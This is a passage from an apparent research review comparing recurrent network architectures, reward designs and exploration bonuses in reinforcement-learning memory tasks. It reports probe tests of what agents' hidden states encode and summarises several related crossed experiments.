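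The effects of architecture and reward depend on whether the agents receive a bonus. Without one, the reward version accounts for about 79% of the variation between the published averages for the five networks with memory, and architecture for about 6%. With the E3B bonus, architecture accounts for 99% and the reward version for less than 1%. GRU scores 0.17 or 0.18 under all four rewards, while GatedDeltaNet scores between 0.58 and 0.65. In this task, the training signal determined whether the agents learned much at all, and the amount learned by those that did depended on their architecture.

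All these figures describe how often agents succeeded. They could look quite different for attention or for the information in the hidden layers.

### Did the bonus change what the networks remembered?

An appendix reports a small test of the agents' hidden states. The researchers wrote down six predictions, then trained linear probes on hidden states recorded from 36 agents over 200 episodes each. The agents used a GRU, LSTM or GatedDeltaNet, with or without E3B, in MysteryPath with one of two rewards or in MemoryS13, with two seeds per combination. In MysteryPath, the probes were trained to detect whether a neighbouring square that the agent had already tried was on the path. In MemoryS13, they were trained to identify the object the agent had seen.

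The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the changes in that score when agents trained with E3B:

| Task and reward | GRU | LSTM | GatedDeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MysteryPath, success only | −0.031 | −0.051 | +0.016 |
| MysteryPath, aligned | +0.003 | +0.001 | −0.020 |
| MemoryS13, success only | +0.048 | +0.086 | 0.000 |

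The main prediction, that E3B would make the path easier to read from the hidden state in MysteryPath when agents earned reward only for success, was wrong. With E3B, GatedDeltaNet's success in this setting more than tripled, but its probe score barely changed. GatedDeltaNet was also expected to gain more than the other two architectures, and it ranked first, but without a real gain. The prediction that E3B would not raise the score under the aligned reward was correct.

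The probes in MemoryS13 couldn't test the corresponding prediction. They could identify the object even from an untrained network's hidden state, with a score of 0.94 to 1.00, because random recurrent connections preserve traces of recent inputs. Without a bonus, trained GRU and LSTM agents scored 0.93 and 0.88, so training hadn't added any readable information. The object was still easy to read from their hidden states, but the agents didn't use this information to choose, and none of the ten runs of either network learned the task.

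Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonus changes which situations an agent reaches but doesn't improve what its hidden state encodes. The results suggest this, but each condition had only two seeds, and the probe in MysteryPath tested one neighbouring square at a time. To succeed, an agent needs the order of many safe steps, and GatedDeltaNet may have stored that order better without affecting the probe's score. The screen also marks squares the agent has tried, and a probe given only the current observation scored 0.58. A probe for the whole path discovered so far would be a stricter test.

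The researchers' main explanation is that GatedDeltaNet benefits from the bonus because it remembers the path better. If so, some probe should recover more of the path from its hidden state than from GRU's. If none does, GatedDeltaNet's advantage probably comes from how it uses the information.

### When the reward depends on the hidden state

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) also combines a crossed design with probes, in tasks where the correct memory is known exactly. In the simplest task, the agent sees a sequence of zeros and ones and earns a reward if the number of ones ends up even. The agent chooses about half the symbols, and the rest are random. A harder task requires the agent to track the remainder when a binary number is divided by 3.

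Allchin crossed A2C and PPO with two ways of passing the final reward back to earlier steps. One credits every step with the full final reward, and the other discounts it for earlier steps. The numbers show by how many percentage points a probe on a GRU beat always guessing the most common state:

| Algorithm and credit | Even or odd | Remainder by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A2C, full credit | 1 | 2 |
| A2C, discounted credit | 2 | 15 |
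| PPO, full credit | 13 | 34 |
| PPO, discounted credit | 20 | 21 |

The algorithm mattered more on average, but in the harder task discounting added 13 points with A2C and removed 13 with PPO. The algorithms differed partly because A2C learned more slowly. With five times as much training, A2C with full credit also reached 34 points in the harder task, though it never did better than chance in the easier one.

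A GRU trained on the correct answers tracked the state perfectly in both tasks, so its shortfalls came from learning rather than a lack of capacity. Training RetNet the same way would clarify why it failed in TinyReproduce.

The architecture also mattered only when training was effective. With A2C at the normal training length, the probe stayed near chance for every architecture. With PPO, the GRU reached 75% of the best possible success rate in the harder task on sequences longer than those in training. A network that saw only a fixed window of recent symbols reached 55%, and a transformer reached 49%, about as good as random play. This resembles MysteryPath, where the networks with memory performed alike until a bonus or a better reward helped them learn.

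Allchin then added a reward for each symbol based on how much it improved the chances of success. The probe's advantage rose to 30 points in the easier task and 35 in the harder one. Unlike E3B, this reward depends directly on the hidden state that the agent has to track. Both results would make sense if a reward improves memory when it depends on the remembered information, and otherwise mainly changes where the agent goes. One could test this more directly by training MysteryPath agents with either the aligned reward or the success-only reward, both without a bonus, and comparing probes on them.

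### Crossing networks with other training signals

An older experiment varied the activation function, one part of the architecture, together with auxiliary prediction tasks. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained DQN agents to reach a goal in a small maze, then froze the learned representation and tested it on other goals. They combined nine auxiliary tasks with two activation functions, the usual ReLU and FTA, which spreads each unit's output over many units, only a few of which are active.

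Changing the activation function had a larger effect on transfer than any of the auxiliary tasks. FTA representations transferred consistently, with or without an auxiliary task, while many ReLU representations were no better than learning from scratch. ReLU did better when the new goal was very similar to the old one. The representations that transferred best were only moderately sparse. So architecture can affect transfer more than the training signal does, even when only one layer changes. However, all the main tasks used the same simple reward for reaching a goal.

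*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tests 24 exploration bonuses with each of three ways of training a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. The bonus can't change the model's weights directly, so it influences the model only through the experience the agent collects. In Craftax, a game about gathering resources and making tools, the best kind of bonus depended on how the model learned its representation. Curiosity bonuses worked best with models that reconstruct the image, while bonuses that reward the agent for learning distinguishable skills worked better with models that don't. However, the three models also differ in some components, and the comparison measures how well agents perform later, not what the models represent.

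None of these crossed experiments measured what the agents attended to. MysteryPath would be a good place to start, because its agents see ordinary images. Researchers could show all the trained agents the same frames, measure how much each one relies on the goal, its own position and the squares it has tried, and repeat the analysis of variance using these measurements instead of success.
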